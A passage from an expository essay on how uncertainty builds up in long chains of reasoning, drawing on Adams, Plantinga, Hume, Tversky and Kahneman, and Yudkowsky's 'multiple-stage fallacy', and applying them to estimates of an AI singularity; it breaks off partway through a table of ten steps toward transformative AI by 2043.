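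The uncertainty of a claim is the probability that it is false. Adams's theorem is that the uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion cannot exceed the sum of the uncertainties of its premises. Four premises with probabilities of 0.95 have uncertainties of 0.05 each, which add up to 0.2, so the conclusion has a probability of at least 0.8. If the premises were independent, the probability that all four are true would be 0.81, only slightly above this minimum.

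Edgington proves that the chance that a valid argument's conclusion is false can't exceed the sum of the chances that each premise is false. A conclusion can't be less probable than a single premise that entails it. For example, nobody should be more confident that a shape is square than that it has four sides. Several premises can be joined by "and" into one, which is false if any of them is false. The chance of that can't exceed the sum of their separate chances of being false, because the sum counts cases where several are false more than once. The lower Fréchet bound expresses the same fact.

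The guarantee depends on the argument being valid. Edgington imagines someone who is 90% sure that Mary will get a higher mark than John in a test, and 80% sure that John will get a higher mark than Sue. That person must be at least 70% sure that Mary will get a higher mark than Sue. In a tennis tournament, though, Mary could beat John and John could beat Sue even if Mary would lose to Sue, so someone can be 90% sure of the first result and 80% sure of the second, and still think that Mary has no chance against Sue.

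A missing premise can therefore weaken an argument more than a doubtful premise can. Giving a premise a probability of 0.95 instead of 1 lowers the conclusion's guaranteed minimum probability by at most 0.05, but a gap in the logic can remove that guarantee entirely. Ceglowski's six premises have such a gap, so even if all six were certain, they would not guarantee any minimum probability for a singularity.

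Adams and Levine also conclude, in *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences*, that the worst case can occur if the conclusion depends on every premise. With 20 such premises, each with a probability of 0.95, the uncertainties add up to 1, so the conclusion's guaranteed minimum probability is 0. In the lottery paradox, an extreme example, each of a million tickets will almost certainly lose, but the conclusion that they will all lose is false.

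An argument is more reliable when its conclusion doesn't depend on every premise being true. Adams and Levine describe a telephone survey in which 629 of 1,000 people say they are Democrats. Each answer is reliable enough to accept by itself, but it would be rash to conclude that exactly 629 of them are Democrats. It seems reasonable to conclude that at least 600 are, because that conclusion doesn't depend on any particular answer being true.

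Suppose that each answer has a 1% chance of being wrong. The claim that at least 600 are Democrats is false only if 30 or more of the 629 are mistaken or lying. The expected number of wrong answers among them is 6.29. Even if errors always came in batches of 30, such a batch could occur at most 21% of the time, since 6.29/30 is about 0.21. The claim is therefore at least 79% likely to be true, however the errors depend on one another. An advocate of the singularity can likewise defend a conclusion that would hold even if some of the supporting claims were false, instead of a timetable that requires every milestone.

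Adams and Levine's theorem covers factual premises. They note that products of probabilities can replace sums of uncertainties when premises that begin with "if", such as Chalmers's extension and amplification premises, are measured by conditional probabilities. If Chalmers's three premises each get 0.5, their uncertainties add up to 1.5, which sets no lower limit above zero on the probability of his conclusion. The chain rule still gives the conclusion a probability of at least 0.125.

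### Other routes to the conclusion

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives a minimum for the probability of the conclusion, because the conclusion may be true even if a step is false. In an example from the philosopher Plantinga's *Warranted Christian Belief*, the probability that Paul will be at a party is 0.9, and the probability that Eleonore will be there if Paul is there is also 0.9. The probability that Eleonore will be there is therefore at least 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. It may be higher, because she might come without him. If the probability that she comes when he doesn't is 0.5, the total is 0.81 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.86.

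In general, if R is one route to a conclusion C, then

P(C) = P(C/R) × P(R) + P(C/not-R) × P(not-R)

A chained argument usually covers only the first part of this sum.

Suppose someone considers two routes to a singularity, machine learning and brain emulation. They give machine learning a 0.6 chance of reaching the human level, a 0.7 chance of then surpassing it, and a 0.5 chance of then leading to superintelligence through machines improving machines. Multiplying these gives the first route a probability of 0.21. Brain emulation adds to this only in the futures where machine learning falls short, which have a total probability of 0.79. If emulation has a 0.2 chance of success in those futures, it adds about 0.16, so the probability of a singularity is about 0.37. Adding the two routes' overall probabilities would count twice any future in which both succeed.

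Even 0.37 may be too high, because the same obstacle could block both routes. Machine learning has a 0.4 chance of failing at the first step, 0.18 at the second and 0.21 at the third. If it fails at the third, that may be because better designers can't keep making correspondingly better machines, in which case emulated designers couldn't either. If emulation can succeed only where machine learning failed at the first or second step, it adds 0.2 × (0.4 + 0.18), or about 0.12, and the total drops to 0.33.

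A sceptic who breaks a scenario into many detailed steps, multiplies their probabilities and gets a tiny product has shown that this particular scenario is improbable. To show that a singularity is improbable, the sceptic also has to account for the other ways it could happen. An advocate who mentions other routes has to estimate their probabilities too, and can't assume that they add enough to make a singularity likely.

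### When the argument itself is flawed

So far the calculations have assumed that the argument has been put together correctly. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worried about this in connection with global catastrophes. If a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion, that is really the probability given that the report's argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument is sound. Then

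P(X) = P(X/A) × P(A) + P(X/not-A) × P(not-A)

Suppose the argument has only a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening if the argument is flawed. The chance that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens is then one in a million. The overall probability of catastrophe is about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the report is wrong.

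The formula matters most for extreme estimates, lowering very high ones and raising very low ones. Suppose an advocate's argument gives a singularity a probability of 0.99 and a sceptic's gives it 0.001. If each argument has a 0.8 chance of being sound, and the probability of a singularity is 0.3 when the argument is unsound, the advocate's estimate falls to 0.85 and the sceptic's rises to 0.06, about 60 times the original.

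Ord and colleagues admit that the probability of the event given a flawed argument, here 0.3, is usually even harder to estimate than the chance of a flaw. It isn't zero by default, because a bad argument can have a true conclusion. A reasonable choice is the probability the person would have assigned to the event without the argument.

To estimate the chance of a flaw, they divide an argument into theory, model and calculation:

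P(A) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate, given the theory) × P(calculation correct)

"Adequate" means good enough to predict the relevant features at the precision required. In Solomonoff's argument, the theory is that computing gets cheaper faster when more researchers work on it. The model is a pair of equations, and the calculation gives the date when the research community becomes infinite. Someone might give the theory, model and calculation probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.99, which multiply to about 0.40. Whether the model is adequate depends on what it is used for. Solomonoff trusted it for growth by a factor of 100, but not near the infinite point.

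Ord and colleagues cite a check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* that found errors in roughly 11% of statistical results, largely from rounding and copying. They also cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal got as much scrutiny as the best ones. They treat retraction rates as a lower bound on the rate of serious flaws, since a seriously flawed paper may not be retracted. Arguments for a singularity use less settled theory than most of these papers, so one in a thousand would be far too low an estimate of the chance that such an argument is flawed.

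Someone who uses this formula on a chained argument should avoid counting the same doubt twice. If they have already lowered the probability of the amplification premise because they doubt it, they shouldn't lower P(A) for the same reason. P(A) should reflect only problems that the probabilities of the steps leave out, such as a missing premise, a word that changes its meaning or an arithmetic mistake.

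### Hume's endless doubts

Ord and colleagues add that no argument can fully allow for the possibility that it is itself flawed, since this would take a further, higher-level argument. That argument could also be flawed, as could the next one. If someone kept allowing for these possible flaws, would they end up with no confidence at all?

The philosopher David Hume argued that if people relied on reason alone, repeated doubts about their own judgement would leave "nothing of the original probability" of a belief. In *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, part of *A Treatise of Human Nature*, he begins with mathematics. Its rules are certain, but people make mistakes in applying them, so even a careful proof is only probably right. A sensible person therefore corrects their first judgement by considering how reliable their judgement has been. This correction is itself a judgement and may be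 wrong, so it needs correcting in turn. Hume thought each new doubt would lower the probability further, however slightly.

He didn't think anyone really ends up in this state. He wrote that nature makes people judge, just as it makes them breathe. After the first couple of reflections the mind is straining, and further doubts have little effect on it. He concluded that belief belongs more to the feeling part of human nature than to the thinking part.

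Peijnenburg and Atkinson (2020) look for the mistake in Hume's argument in *The worst ever conceived by a man of genius*, a title taken from another philosopher's verdict on it. Many interpreters had assumed that Hume was multiplying probabilities below 1, so that the product shrinks towards zero. But a belief can be true even if one's assessment of it is wrong. As with the two routes to a singularity, the calculation must therefore add the probability that the assessment is wrong and the belief is still true.

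In their example, a claim has a probability of 0.9 if the judgement supporting it is correct and 0.5 if it is not. That judgement depends in the same way on another, and so on for ever. The claim's probability is 0.9 with one supporting judgement, 0.86 with two, 0.844 with three, and 5/6, or about 0.83, with infinitely many. Each further doubt changes the probability less than the one before. With other starting numbers, the probability can rise as doubts are added.

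If we change the 0.5 to 0, however, the sequence becomes 0.9, 0.81, 0.73 and so on, approaching 0 as Hume feared. This happens in a strict chain of events, such as Rosa's train and bus. A long series of events that must all happen can therefore become very improbable, even though endless doubts about one's own judgement need not destroy a belief.

Even an endless chain of steps can have a probability above zero, because, as the philosopher W. V. Quine pointed out, a product of infinitely many numbers below 1 can stay above zero if the numbers approach 1 fast enough. Peijnenburg and Atkinson think this is irrelevant as a criticism of Hume, who had steady losses in mind. It is more relevant to an intelligence explosion, because the amplification premise covers many generations of machines in one step. If each generation has a 0.99 chance of designing a better one, the chance of getting through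 100 generations is only 0.37. If the risk of failure instead starts at 0.1 and falls tenfold with each generation, the chance of getting through them all is 0.9 × 0.99 × 0.999 and so on, which never falls below 0.89. An advocate therefore needs to explain whether designing a better machine would get harder or easier with each generation.

### Plantinga's dwindling probabilities

Plantinga made the best-known modern argument that long chains decay. His target was the attempt to establish Christianity from historical evidence without relying on faith. He divided it into six steps and gave each one what he considered a generous probability, conditional on the steps above it:

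| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| God exists | At least 0.9 |
| God would make some kind of revelation to humankind | 0.9 to 1 |
| Jesus's teachings can sensibly be extended to the central Christian claims | 0.7 to 0.9 |
| Jesus rose from the dead | 0.6 to 0.8 |
| In raising him, God endorsed his teachings | 0.9 |
| The extension of those teachings is true | 0.7 to 0.9 |

Multiplying the lowest figures gives 0.21, and by Plantinga's reckoning the midpoints give 0.35. He accepted that the true probability could be higher, and that exact numbers are "ludicrous" in such a case. But he concluded that someone with only the historical evidence should be agnostic. (Plantinga is a Christian, and thinks that belief has another source.)

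He calls this the principle of dwindling probabilities. Someone who has shown that a step is probable can't then treat it as known when assessing the next step. They have to keep multiplying the probabilities. For example, a fair die probably won't land on 1, and the same is true of each of the other faces. Anyone who added all six of these claims to their knowledge would have to conclude that the die won't land on any face.

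This is a fair warning about arguments for a singularity too. Nordmann criticizes the same shortcut when he complains that the "if" disappears from speculative arguments. But does it follow that a long argument can never make its conclusion very probable?

The philosopher Richard Swinburne, whose work Plantinga was criticising, says no. In *Response to Plantinga's Argument from "Dwindling Probabilities"*, he first points out that Plantinga mentions the other routes to the conclusion but then ignores them. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives the probability that the whole story is true, but the conclusion could be true even if part of the story is false.

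Swinburne also argues that conditional probabilities can be very high. Suppose someone randomly samples 90 of 100 widgets and finds them all red. It would be reasonable to assign a probability of 0.9 to all 100 being red. This is a chain of ten steps, since the 91st widget must be red, then the 92nd, and so on. For the product to be 0.9, the conditional probabilities must average about 0.99. They can be that high because each red widget supports the prediction about the next, much like the six technical steps with a common cause.

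His last objection is that Plantinga introduces all the evidence at the start, so each further claim can only lower the total probability. Swinburne had introduced new historical evidence with each new claim, which can raise the probability.

Timothy McGrew raised a related objection in *Has Plantinga refuted the historical argument?* (2004). Plantinga responded, and Timothy and Lydia McGrew replied in *On the historical argument* (2006). According to Lydia McGrew's summary in *Of Generic Gods and Generic Men* (2018), Plantinga had confused a prior probability with a posterior one, which takes the evidence into account. The probability of God's existence on general background knowledge sets no upper limit on the probability of the resurrection given the specific testimony for it.

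The point holds whatever one thinks of that testimony. Suppose someone gives human-level AI a probability of 0.2, and gives 0.1 to its arriving and then designing a better machine than any human could. A laboratory publishes evidence that would be 50 times as likely if both things had happened as if they hadn't. The odds on both move from 1 to 9 to 50 to 9, a probability of 0.85. Two steps are now far more probable than one step was before. (On the new evidence, of course, the first step alone is at least as probable as the pair.)

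Thomas Crisp tried to rescue Plantinga's conclusion. He accepted that a prior doesn't generally set such a limit, but argued that the evidence for the resurrection hardly bears on whether any god exists. If that evidence were twice as likely with a god as without one, a prior of 0.5 would rise only to 0.67. Lydia McGrew answers that people can often judge the ratio of two probabilities without knowing both of them. She imagines getting a philosophical email from a man in Croatia, a country she has never heard of. She would have no idea how likely Croatians are to write to her, but it would be absurd to refuse to learn anything from the email for that reason.

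Plantinga is right that the probabilities of the steps must be multiplied when the evidence is fixed, but the McGrews are right that new evidence can raise the result. Someone who estimated the probability of a singularity in 2010 had almost no direct evidence about the later steps, so they had to multiply and accept a lower probability, which later evidence could raise. The number of steps alone is also not a good objection to an argument, because ten steps at 0.99 each have a higher combined probability (about 0.90) than two at 0.9 each (0.81).

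### Evidence that doesn't carry along the chain

Checking only neighbouring steps is not enough, because A can make B more probable, and B can make C more probable, without A making C more probable.

If one claim supports a second, and the second supports a third, the first may not support the third. For example, a card drawn from a shuffled deck must be red if it is a heart, so being a heart supports being red. If the card is red, the chance that it is a diamond rises from a quarter to a half, so being red supports being a diamond. But a heart can't be a diamond. *A weaker condition for transitivity in probabilistic support* (Roche, 2012) discusses a case with the same pattern, in which the last claim has a probability of one half given the middle one, but zero given the first two together.

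*A Condition for Transitivity in Probabilistic Support* (Shogenji 2003) identifies a condition under which support does pass from the first claim in a chain to the last. The middle claim has to "screen off" the first from the last, which means that once we know whether the middle claim is true, learning the first doesn't change the probability of the last. Suppose Rosa texts that her train is on time. Her text makes it more likely that the train is on time, and if the train is on time, she is more likely to catch the bus. If the text is relevant to whether she catches the bus only because it is evidence about the train, then the text also makes it more likely that she will catch the bus.

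Arguments about AI can easily fail this condition. Imagine 100 AI systems that take an exam meant to test research ability:

| Systems | Number | Pass the exam | Can do research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the exam's answers | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Other systems that pass | 30 | 30 | 29 |
| Systems that fail | 60 | 0 | 6 |

Systems trained on the answers are more likely to pass, since all ten of them do, compared with 40% of systems overall. Systems that pass are more likely to be able to do research, since 75% of them can, compared with 36% overall. Yet only 10% of the systems trained on the answers can do research, because the training lets them pass without that ability.

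The chain rule gives the right answer as long as each factor is conditional on all the earlier steps. The probability that a system picked at random was trained on the answers, passes and can do research is 0.1 × 1 × 0.1, or 1%. If the last factor were conditional only on passing, it would be 0.75, and the result would be 7.5%.

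## Estimating each step without a built-in bias

The chain rule is sound, but people make predictable mistakes when they estimate the probabilities that go into it. A coherent story can make a chain of events seem more likely than it is, while splitting the same chain into many doubtful steps can make it seem less likely.

### Why detail seems convincing

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability of both that suspension and a Russian invasion of Poland. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the two events together. The two together can't be more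 probable than the suspension alone, because the suspension happens in every case where both events happen.

The conjunction fallacy is judging a combination of events to be more probable than one of the events in it. For example, 245 students estimated a 2.2% probability of a flood somewhere in North America in which more than 1,000 people drown, but a 3.1% probability of an earthquake in California causing such a flood.

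The best-known example is a description of Linda, who is 31, outspoken and bright, studied philosophy and cared deeply about social justice. Of 142 students, 85% thought it more probable that Linda was a bank teller and an active feminist than that she was a bank teller. Expertise did little to prevent this error. When doctors ranked symptoms by how likely a patient was to have them, an average of 91% of their rankings put a pair of symptoms above the less likely of the two on its own.

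People misjudge the Linda case because she resembles a feminist, but in forecasts cause and effect matters more. Tversky and Kahneman asked students about Mr F., a man drawn at random from a health survey, and 58% thought it more probable that he was over 55 and had had a heart attack than that he had had a heart attack. When the man over 55 was someone else in the survey, only 29% made the corresponding mistake. If one event could cause another, people find it more natural to judge how likely the effect is given the cause than how likely it is that both happen. The first probability is higher, and it pulls up their estimate of the second.

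Arguments for a singularity are full of causes and effects. One might say that AI laboratories will automate their own research, that progress will then speed up, and that superintelligence will follow by 2040. This may seem more likely than the bare claim that superintelligence will exist by 2040, but it can't be. Yudkowsky's *Conjunction Fallacy* suggests that people should count the details in their favourite futurist's predictions.

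People also misjudge probabilities when they know they have to combine several events. Bar-Hillel (1973), in *On the subjective probability of compound events*, asked people to choose between a gamble on a single event and a gamble on a series of such events. They judged the probability of the series to be too close to that of a single event, so they overestimated the chance that every event would happen and underestimated the chance that at least one would.

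Suppose a bag contains 90% red marbles, and a bet pays out if seven draws in a row are red, with each marble put back after it is drawn. The probability of winning is 0.9⁷, or about 0.48, slightly worse than a coin toss, but anyone who focuses on the 90% will prefer it to the coin. Now suppose that only 10% of the marbles are red, and the bet pays out if at least one of seven draws is red. The probability is about 0.52, slightly better than the coin, but the bet feels worse. A chained argument is like the first bet because every step has to hold, so people will tend to overrate the argument and underrate the chance that at least one step fails.

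### How much of this is wording?

Tversky and Kahneman tried to rule out the possibility that people in these experiments may have reasoned well but understood the questions differently. People who saw the two statements about Linda side by side might have taken "Linda is a bank teller" to mean that she is a bank teller and not a feminist. The researchers changed the statement to say that Linda was a bank teller "whether or not" she was active in the feminist movement, and 57% of a new group still rated the combination higher. They also asked 62 of the doctors whether they had assumed that each symptom was the patient's only one, and 60 said no. In Istanbul, each forecaster saw only one version of the question, so, as *Conjunction Fallacy* notes, nobody there had a reason to read "suspension" as "suspension but no invasion".

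Asking for counts instead of percentages had a large effect, though. When students estimated what percentage of men had had heart attacks, and what percentage were over 55 and had had heart attacks, 65% gave a higher figure for the combination. When the question was how many of 100 men fit each description, 25% did. When students also had to estimate first how many of the 100 men were over 55, 11% did.

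The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argues that many supposed biases disappear when people think in frequencies like these. Collins, in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, reviews the dispute that followed and sympathizes with Gigerenzer's programme, but much less with the attempt to pull down the earlier findings. Tversky and Kahneman's own explanation is that counting individual men makes it easy to see that one group contains the other. A rival explanation is that "probability" has several everyday meanings, whereas a number of men has only one. The practical advice is the same on both views. Someone estimating a chain should imagine 100 possible futures and count how many contain each step. (The futures are imaginary, so this adds no evidence. It just makes inconsistencies easier to notice.)

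A stronger objection is that reading about an invasion of Poland reminded one group of forecasters of a plausible way for relations to break down, so they could reasonably have given a higher estimate. In that case the other group hadn't considered enough ways for a breakdown to happen, and their 0.14% was too low. The experiment proves that the two averages are inconsistent, but it can't show which of them was wrong.

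So if a detailed story about AI raises someone's estimate, they should ask whether it describes a route they had overlooked before deciding whether to lower the estimate again. If it does, they should also raise their estimate for the bare claim to at least the probability they give the story.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015 Nate Silver, a statistician known for election forecasts, gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of becoming the Republican candidate for president. He listed six stages Trump would have to get through, from the early free-for-all to the party convention, and gave him a 50% chance at each. Multiplying these gives 0.5⁶, or 1.6%. By March 2016 Trump had passed four of the six. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but the odds on prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, implied 74%. Trump won the nomination.

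Yudkowsky made this the main example of the multiple-stage fallacy, his term for making an event look improbable by splitting it into many steps and giving each too low a probability. He had earlier called it the "Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy", because people often justify the splitting as a precaution against the conjunction fallacy. He blamed three habits: using probabilities that aren't truly conditional, avoiding high probabilities, and forgetting that other routes may lead to the outcome. He did not think other routes mattered much in Silver's case.

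Silver's wording, at least, was conditional. Hot Air's *Donald Trump's six stages of doom* (2015) quotes him as writing that if Trump "made it this far", the party would go to extraordinary lengths to avoid nominating him. Trump was very unpopular with independent voters, and had once supported abortion rights and universal health care. But if he had got that far, he would have done so despite all this, and the party would already have failed to stop him several times. A forecaster can easily write "if he gets this far" without changing their current opinion of him. Yudkowsky admits that even people who know the rule find it hard to change their minds enough about a success they have only imagined.

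Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose there was a 20% chance that Trump was much stronger than he looked and would pass each stage with a probability of 0.9. Otherwise he was as weak as he looked and would pass each with a probability of 0.4. His chance at the first stage is then

0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.5

which is Silver's figure. But his chance of passing all six is

0.2 × 0.9⁶ + 0.8 × 0.4⁶ = 0.11

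or seven times Silver's total. As with the six technical steps that shared a common cause, each success improves the odds on the next. After four, the probability that he is the strong candidate is 87%, and his chance of passing the last two stages is 72%, close to what the markets said. I chose these numbers with hindsight, so they don't prove that Silver should have known better. They do show that an even chance at the first stage doesn't justify an even chance at the sixth.

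Reluctance to assign high probabilities causes a larger error the more steps an argument has. For the markets to be right about Trump, he needed roughly a 90% chance of collecting enough delegates and then an 80% chance of winning at the convention. Yudkowsky notes that those figures would have sounded overconfident without the markets to back them. But someone who never goes above 0.8 can't give a ten-step chain more than 0.11, even if each step deserves 0.98 and the whole chain deserves 0.82. That person ends up at least 89% sure that the event won't happen, even though each estimate sounds modest.

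Silver later wrote, in a passage quoted in *We didn't just get unlucky* (2016), that a 2% or 5% chance for Trump had been too low but that 10% or 15% would have been "entirely appropriate". Giving Trump 70% at each stage instead of 50% would have produced 12%. Wang (2016), in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, agreed with Silver that he had not built a real statistical model, and thought the data had long pointed to Trump. If Wang is right, the main mistake was ignoring evidence, and a single overall guess that ignored the same evidence might have been just as bad.

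Yudkowsky also picked the example after Trump had started winning, so this one failure is weak evidence that the method usually fails. Events with a 2% chance sometimes happen, and many other long shots fail without anyone writing about the forecasts that dismissed them.

### Kaufman's reply

Yudkowsky's other example was the blogger Jeff Kaufman's estimate of how likely cryonics was to work. Cryonics means freezing people after death in the hope that later technology can revive them. Kaufman listed many things that could go wrong and concluded that success was unlikely. Yudkowsky called this an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" case of the fallacy.

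In *Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Kaufman, writing as jefftk (2016), answered point by point. His probabilities were conditional, as a footnote in the original had explained. For example, his estimate of the chance that his cryonics organization would go out of business assumed that society had not collapsed first. He had left out routes other than brain emulation because he thought they were far less likely, and he gave physical revival less than 0.1%. He also did not want to reach a low number. He had decided beforehand how high the probability would have to be for him to sign up, and would have done so if it had been high enough.

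He also conceded that his first version had so many categories for "other" problems that they alone gave cryonics a 75% chance of failing, a flaw he later corrected. And he agreed that it is really hard to imagine having seen the earlier steps succeed. He had tried, reasoning for instance that cost was unlikely to prevent anyone from running a simulated brain, since any society that had got that far would probably have very cheap computers.

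A commenter on Yudkowsky's post showed what Kaufman might still have missed. By Kaufman's figures, the freezing and storage had only about a 3% chance of going well. If they did go well, there would probably be a reason, such as cryonics having become a large and successful industry. In that case, most of the later obstacles would also be less likely, including the lack of technology for recovering the information in the brain. Kaufman would have needed to adjust about 30 probabilities in this way.

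I think Kaufman shows that he didn't multiply the wrong kind of probability, but the commenter's example casts some doubt on his numbers. Yudkowsky's broader advice, never to reason this way, goes too far. The chain rule is a theorem, and anyone who gives a whole chain a probability has implicitly taken a position on its steps. If someone gives a six-step chain 30%, for example, their conditional probabilities must average about 0.82. Another commenter complained that the name is ambiguous, because it could refer to the method or to mistakes in using it. Critics who apply it to an estimate about AI should therefore say which step has the wrong probability, and why.

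### Listing the ways it could happen

Advocates can make the same mistake in reverse. Suppose someone lists ten independent routes to superintelligence and gives each a 5% chance. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If each route deserves only 1%, the chance is about 10%. Few people can reliably judge whether a chance is 1% or 5%, and both sound cautious. Advocates seldom do this calculation in public, however. They are more likely to say that there are many routes and leave the reader to guess the overall chance.

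Kaufman gives a simple test for inconsistencies of this kind. Suppose someone says their country has a 50% chance of going to war, a 50% chance of war with Russia, and a 50% chance of war with China. Unless they think it would never fight one without the other, their last two estimates imply that war is more than 50% likely.

Splitting a chain into ten steps that must all succeed names ten possible failures, just as listing ten routes to an outcome names ten possible successes. In *Support Theory*, Tversky and Koehler (1994) proposed that people give probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. An event usually seems more probable when someone unpacks it by naming the cases it includes, and less probable when someone unpacks the alternative.

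Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, tested this on 59 hospital doctors, who all read the same description of a young woman with abdominal pain. Half of them gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half had a list that added three more diagnoses, including appendicitis. Doctors with the short list gave an average of 50% to everything outside the first two diagnoses, while those with the long list gave the same possibilities 69%. The probability given to gastroenteritis was 31% with the short list and 16% with the long one.

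In another experiment, 52 doctors considered a man of 67 who had just had a heart attack. Each estimated the probability of one outcome, and the averages were:

| Outcome | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| He dies in hospital | 14% |
| He leaves hospital but dies within a year | 26% |
| He lives between one and ten years | 55% |
| He lives more than ten years | 69% |

These outcomes cover every possibility without overlapping, so the estimates should add up to 100%, but they add up to 164%. People overrate a named outcome when several alternatives are left unnamed. The doctors were not simply exaggerating every estimate, because when the only outcomes were surviving the hospital stay or dying during it, medical students' estimates for the same patient added up to 99%. One group put his chance of surviving at 78% on average, and another put his chance of dying at 21%.

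"There will be a singularity by 2060" is a named outcome of this kind. The alternative includes a plateau in ability, a ban, a war, an economic slump, and progress slow enough that the singularity arrives in 2090. Someone who thinks only about the singularity is likely to overestimate its probability, but may underestimate it after reading a long list of obstacles.

Unpacking doesn't always raise an estimate, though. Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues, in *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, found that naming typical cases made no difference and naming atypical ones lowered the estimate. People thought death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" less probable than death from "a disease", as Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Gopalakrishna Pillai explain in *Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment*. They may have thought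 mainly about the listed diseases and forgotten more common ones. Hadjichristidis and colleagues also found that varied examples produce higher estimates overall than similar ones. For example, a businessman's trip to Warsaw, Marseilles, Helsinki or some other European city seems more likely than one to Warsaw, Budapest, Prague or some other European city.

Attaching a number to each route can also make the whole seem less likely. In an experiment in *The Unlikelihood Effect* by Karmarkar and Kupor (2022), everyone learned that they had a 58% chance of catching an infection from a flea bite. Some then read a list of seven kinds of flea that spread it, and others read the same list with a small probability for each flea, such as 8%, adding up to 58%. Across their experiments, Karmarkar and Kupor found that people who see the small probabilities judge the outcome less likely, even when they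 also see the total. People seem to average the figures instead of adding them. In some cases, mentioning an extra route lowered the impression of likelihood although it raised the actual probability. (The participants in the flea experiment answered on a sliding scale from "not likely at all" to "extremely likely", so this measures an impression and not a calculation.)

A reader therefore can't correct for the bias a list creates by always raising or always lowering the estimate. A few vivid routes to a singularity may make it seem too likely when they have no numbers attached, and too unlikely when they are marked 3%, 5% and 4%.

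### Does splitting a forecast make it better?

There is good evidence that splitting a question makes people's answers more consistent. In Tversky and Kahneman's survey question about heart attacks, asking first for the percentage of men over 55 cut the rate of mistakes from 65% to 31%. They concluded that breaking a judgement into parts gives some protection against errors, though people still have to estimate most of the parts by intuition. But consistent estimates can be wrong, and a forecaster needs to know whether splitting also makes them more accurate.

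Kaufman points to conversion funnels, which businesses use to estimate how many people will complete a process such as buying something on a website. The business estimates the share of people who get past each step, then multiplies those shares together. He says this works much better than guessing the overall rate. The commenter who took part in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting study, recalled that its best forecasters split questions into stages all the time. But this is testimony from two people, neither of whom compared split and unsplit forecasts of the same distant events.

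The website example is also much easier to estimate than a singularity. A business can count how many visitors reach the payment page, and it soon finds out if an estimate was wrong. We have no such data on how often human-level machines go on to design better ones. Splitting probably helps most when it isolates a step that someone can measure. If it only replaces one guess with six, the answer may just depend on the number of steps.

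### Checking the numbers against each other

Nobody can eliminate these biases, so the best protection is to estimate the probability in several ways that are prone to different biases. Suppose Ines wants to estimate the probability that machines improving machines will produce superintelligence by 2100.

She should estimate the overall probability before the probability of each step, because the product of the steps will be hard to ignore once she has calculated it. Her first guess is 40%. She then goes through Chalmers's three premises in order, with 2100 as the deadline for each. She gives human-level AI 0.8, greater-than-human AI 0.7 if human-level AI happens, and superintelligence 0.5 if both happen. The product is 28%, well below her first guess.

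To find out where the difference comes from, she works backwards from the ways the century could end. She imagines 100 futures and sorts them by how far AI has got by 2100:

| Furthest point reached by 2100 | Futures |
|---|---|
| Less than human-level AI | 20 |
| Human-level AI | 8 |
| Greater-than-human AI | 36 |
| Superintelligence | 36 |

Human-level AI arrives in 80 of these futures, and greater-than-human AI in 72 of those 80, which is 90%. But when she worked forwards, she gave that step only 70%, which would leave 24 futures in which AI matches an average person but still hasn't passed the most intelligent one by 2100. She can think of reasons for a few such futures, such as a ban, but not for 24. Her 70% sounded cautious, but she had no good reason for it, so she changes it to 90%, and the product rises to 36%.

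Next she merges the first two steps and asks herself directly how likely greater-than-human AI is by 2100. She says 70%, close to the 72% she now gets from the separate steps. Then she splits the last step into three: machines take over most AI research (0.8), their improvements don't dwindle away (0.7), and nobody stops them (0.8). These multiply to 0.45 instead of 0.5, which lowers her total slightly, to 32%. If she had split the step into six parts and given each 0.8, her total would have dropped to 19%, though she would have learned nothing new about AI. Six parts have to average 0.89 to keep the original 0.5, so she would need a specific reason to go lower.

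When two methods disagree, neither is automatically right. If Ines can't explain the difference, she should report the range, here about 32% to 40%, and treat it as the minimum uncertainty in her estimate.

Ines should also describe both sides in equal detail. Redelmeier and colleagues advise doctors to compare possibilities described at similar levels of detail, and suggest that spelling out the alternatives to a favoured diagnosis may reduce overconfidence. If she has named five things that could prevent a singularity, she should also name how people or machines might get round each one, and then estimate the overall probability again.

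## Three published chains worked through with their numbers

Ines and her numbers are imaginary, but several people have published real chains, and readers can check much of the arithmetic with a calculator. The three below are a ten-step list by two sceptics, a six-step list for which outside reviewers made their own estimates, and a computer simulation that its makers keep revising.

### Ten steps to transformative AI by 2043

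In 2023 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy ran an essay contest about the future of AI. Its rules defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as, roughly, AI that could do almost any valuable job for no more than a person would charge. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, called this transformative AGI and stressed how high the bar was. Even superhuman AI would fall short if it cost too much to run. They listed ten things that had to happen by 2043, each with a probability conditional on the ones above it:

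| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| People invent the algorithms | 60% |
| People find a way for AGIs to learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running one costs less than $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% |
| People invent cheap, good robots and build them at scale | 60% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail the work | 70% |
| Delays caused by AI itself don't derail it | 90% |
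| Wars don't derail it | 70% |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% |
| Severe depressions don't derail it | 95% |

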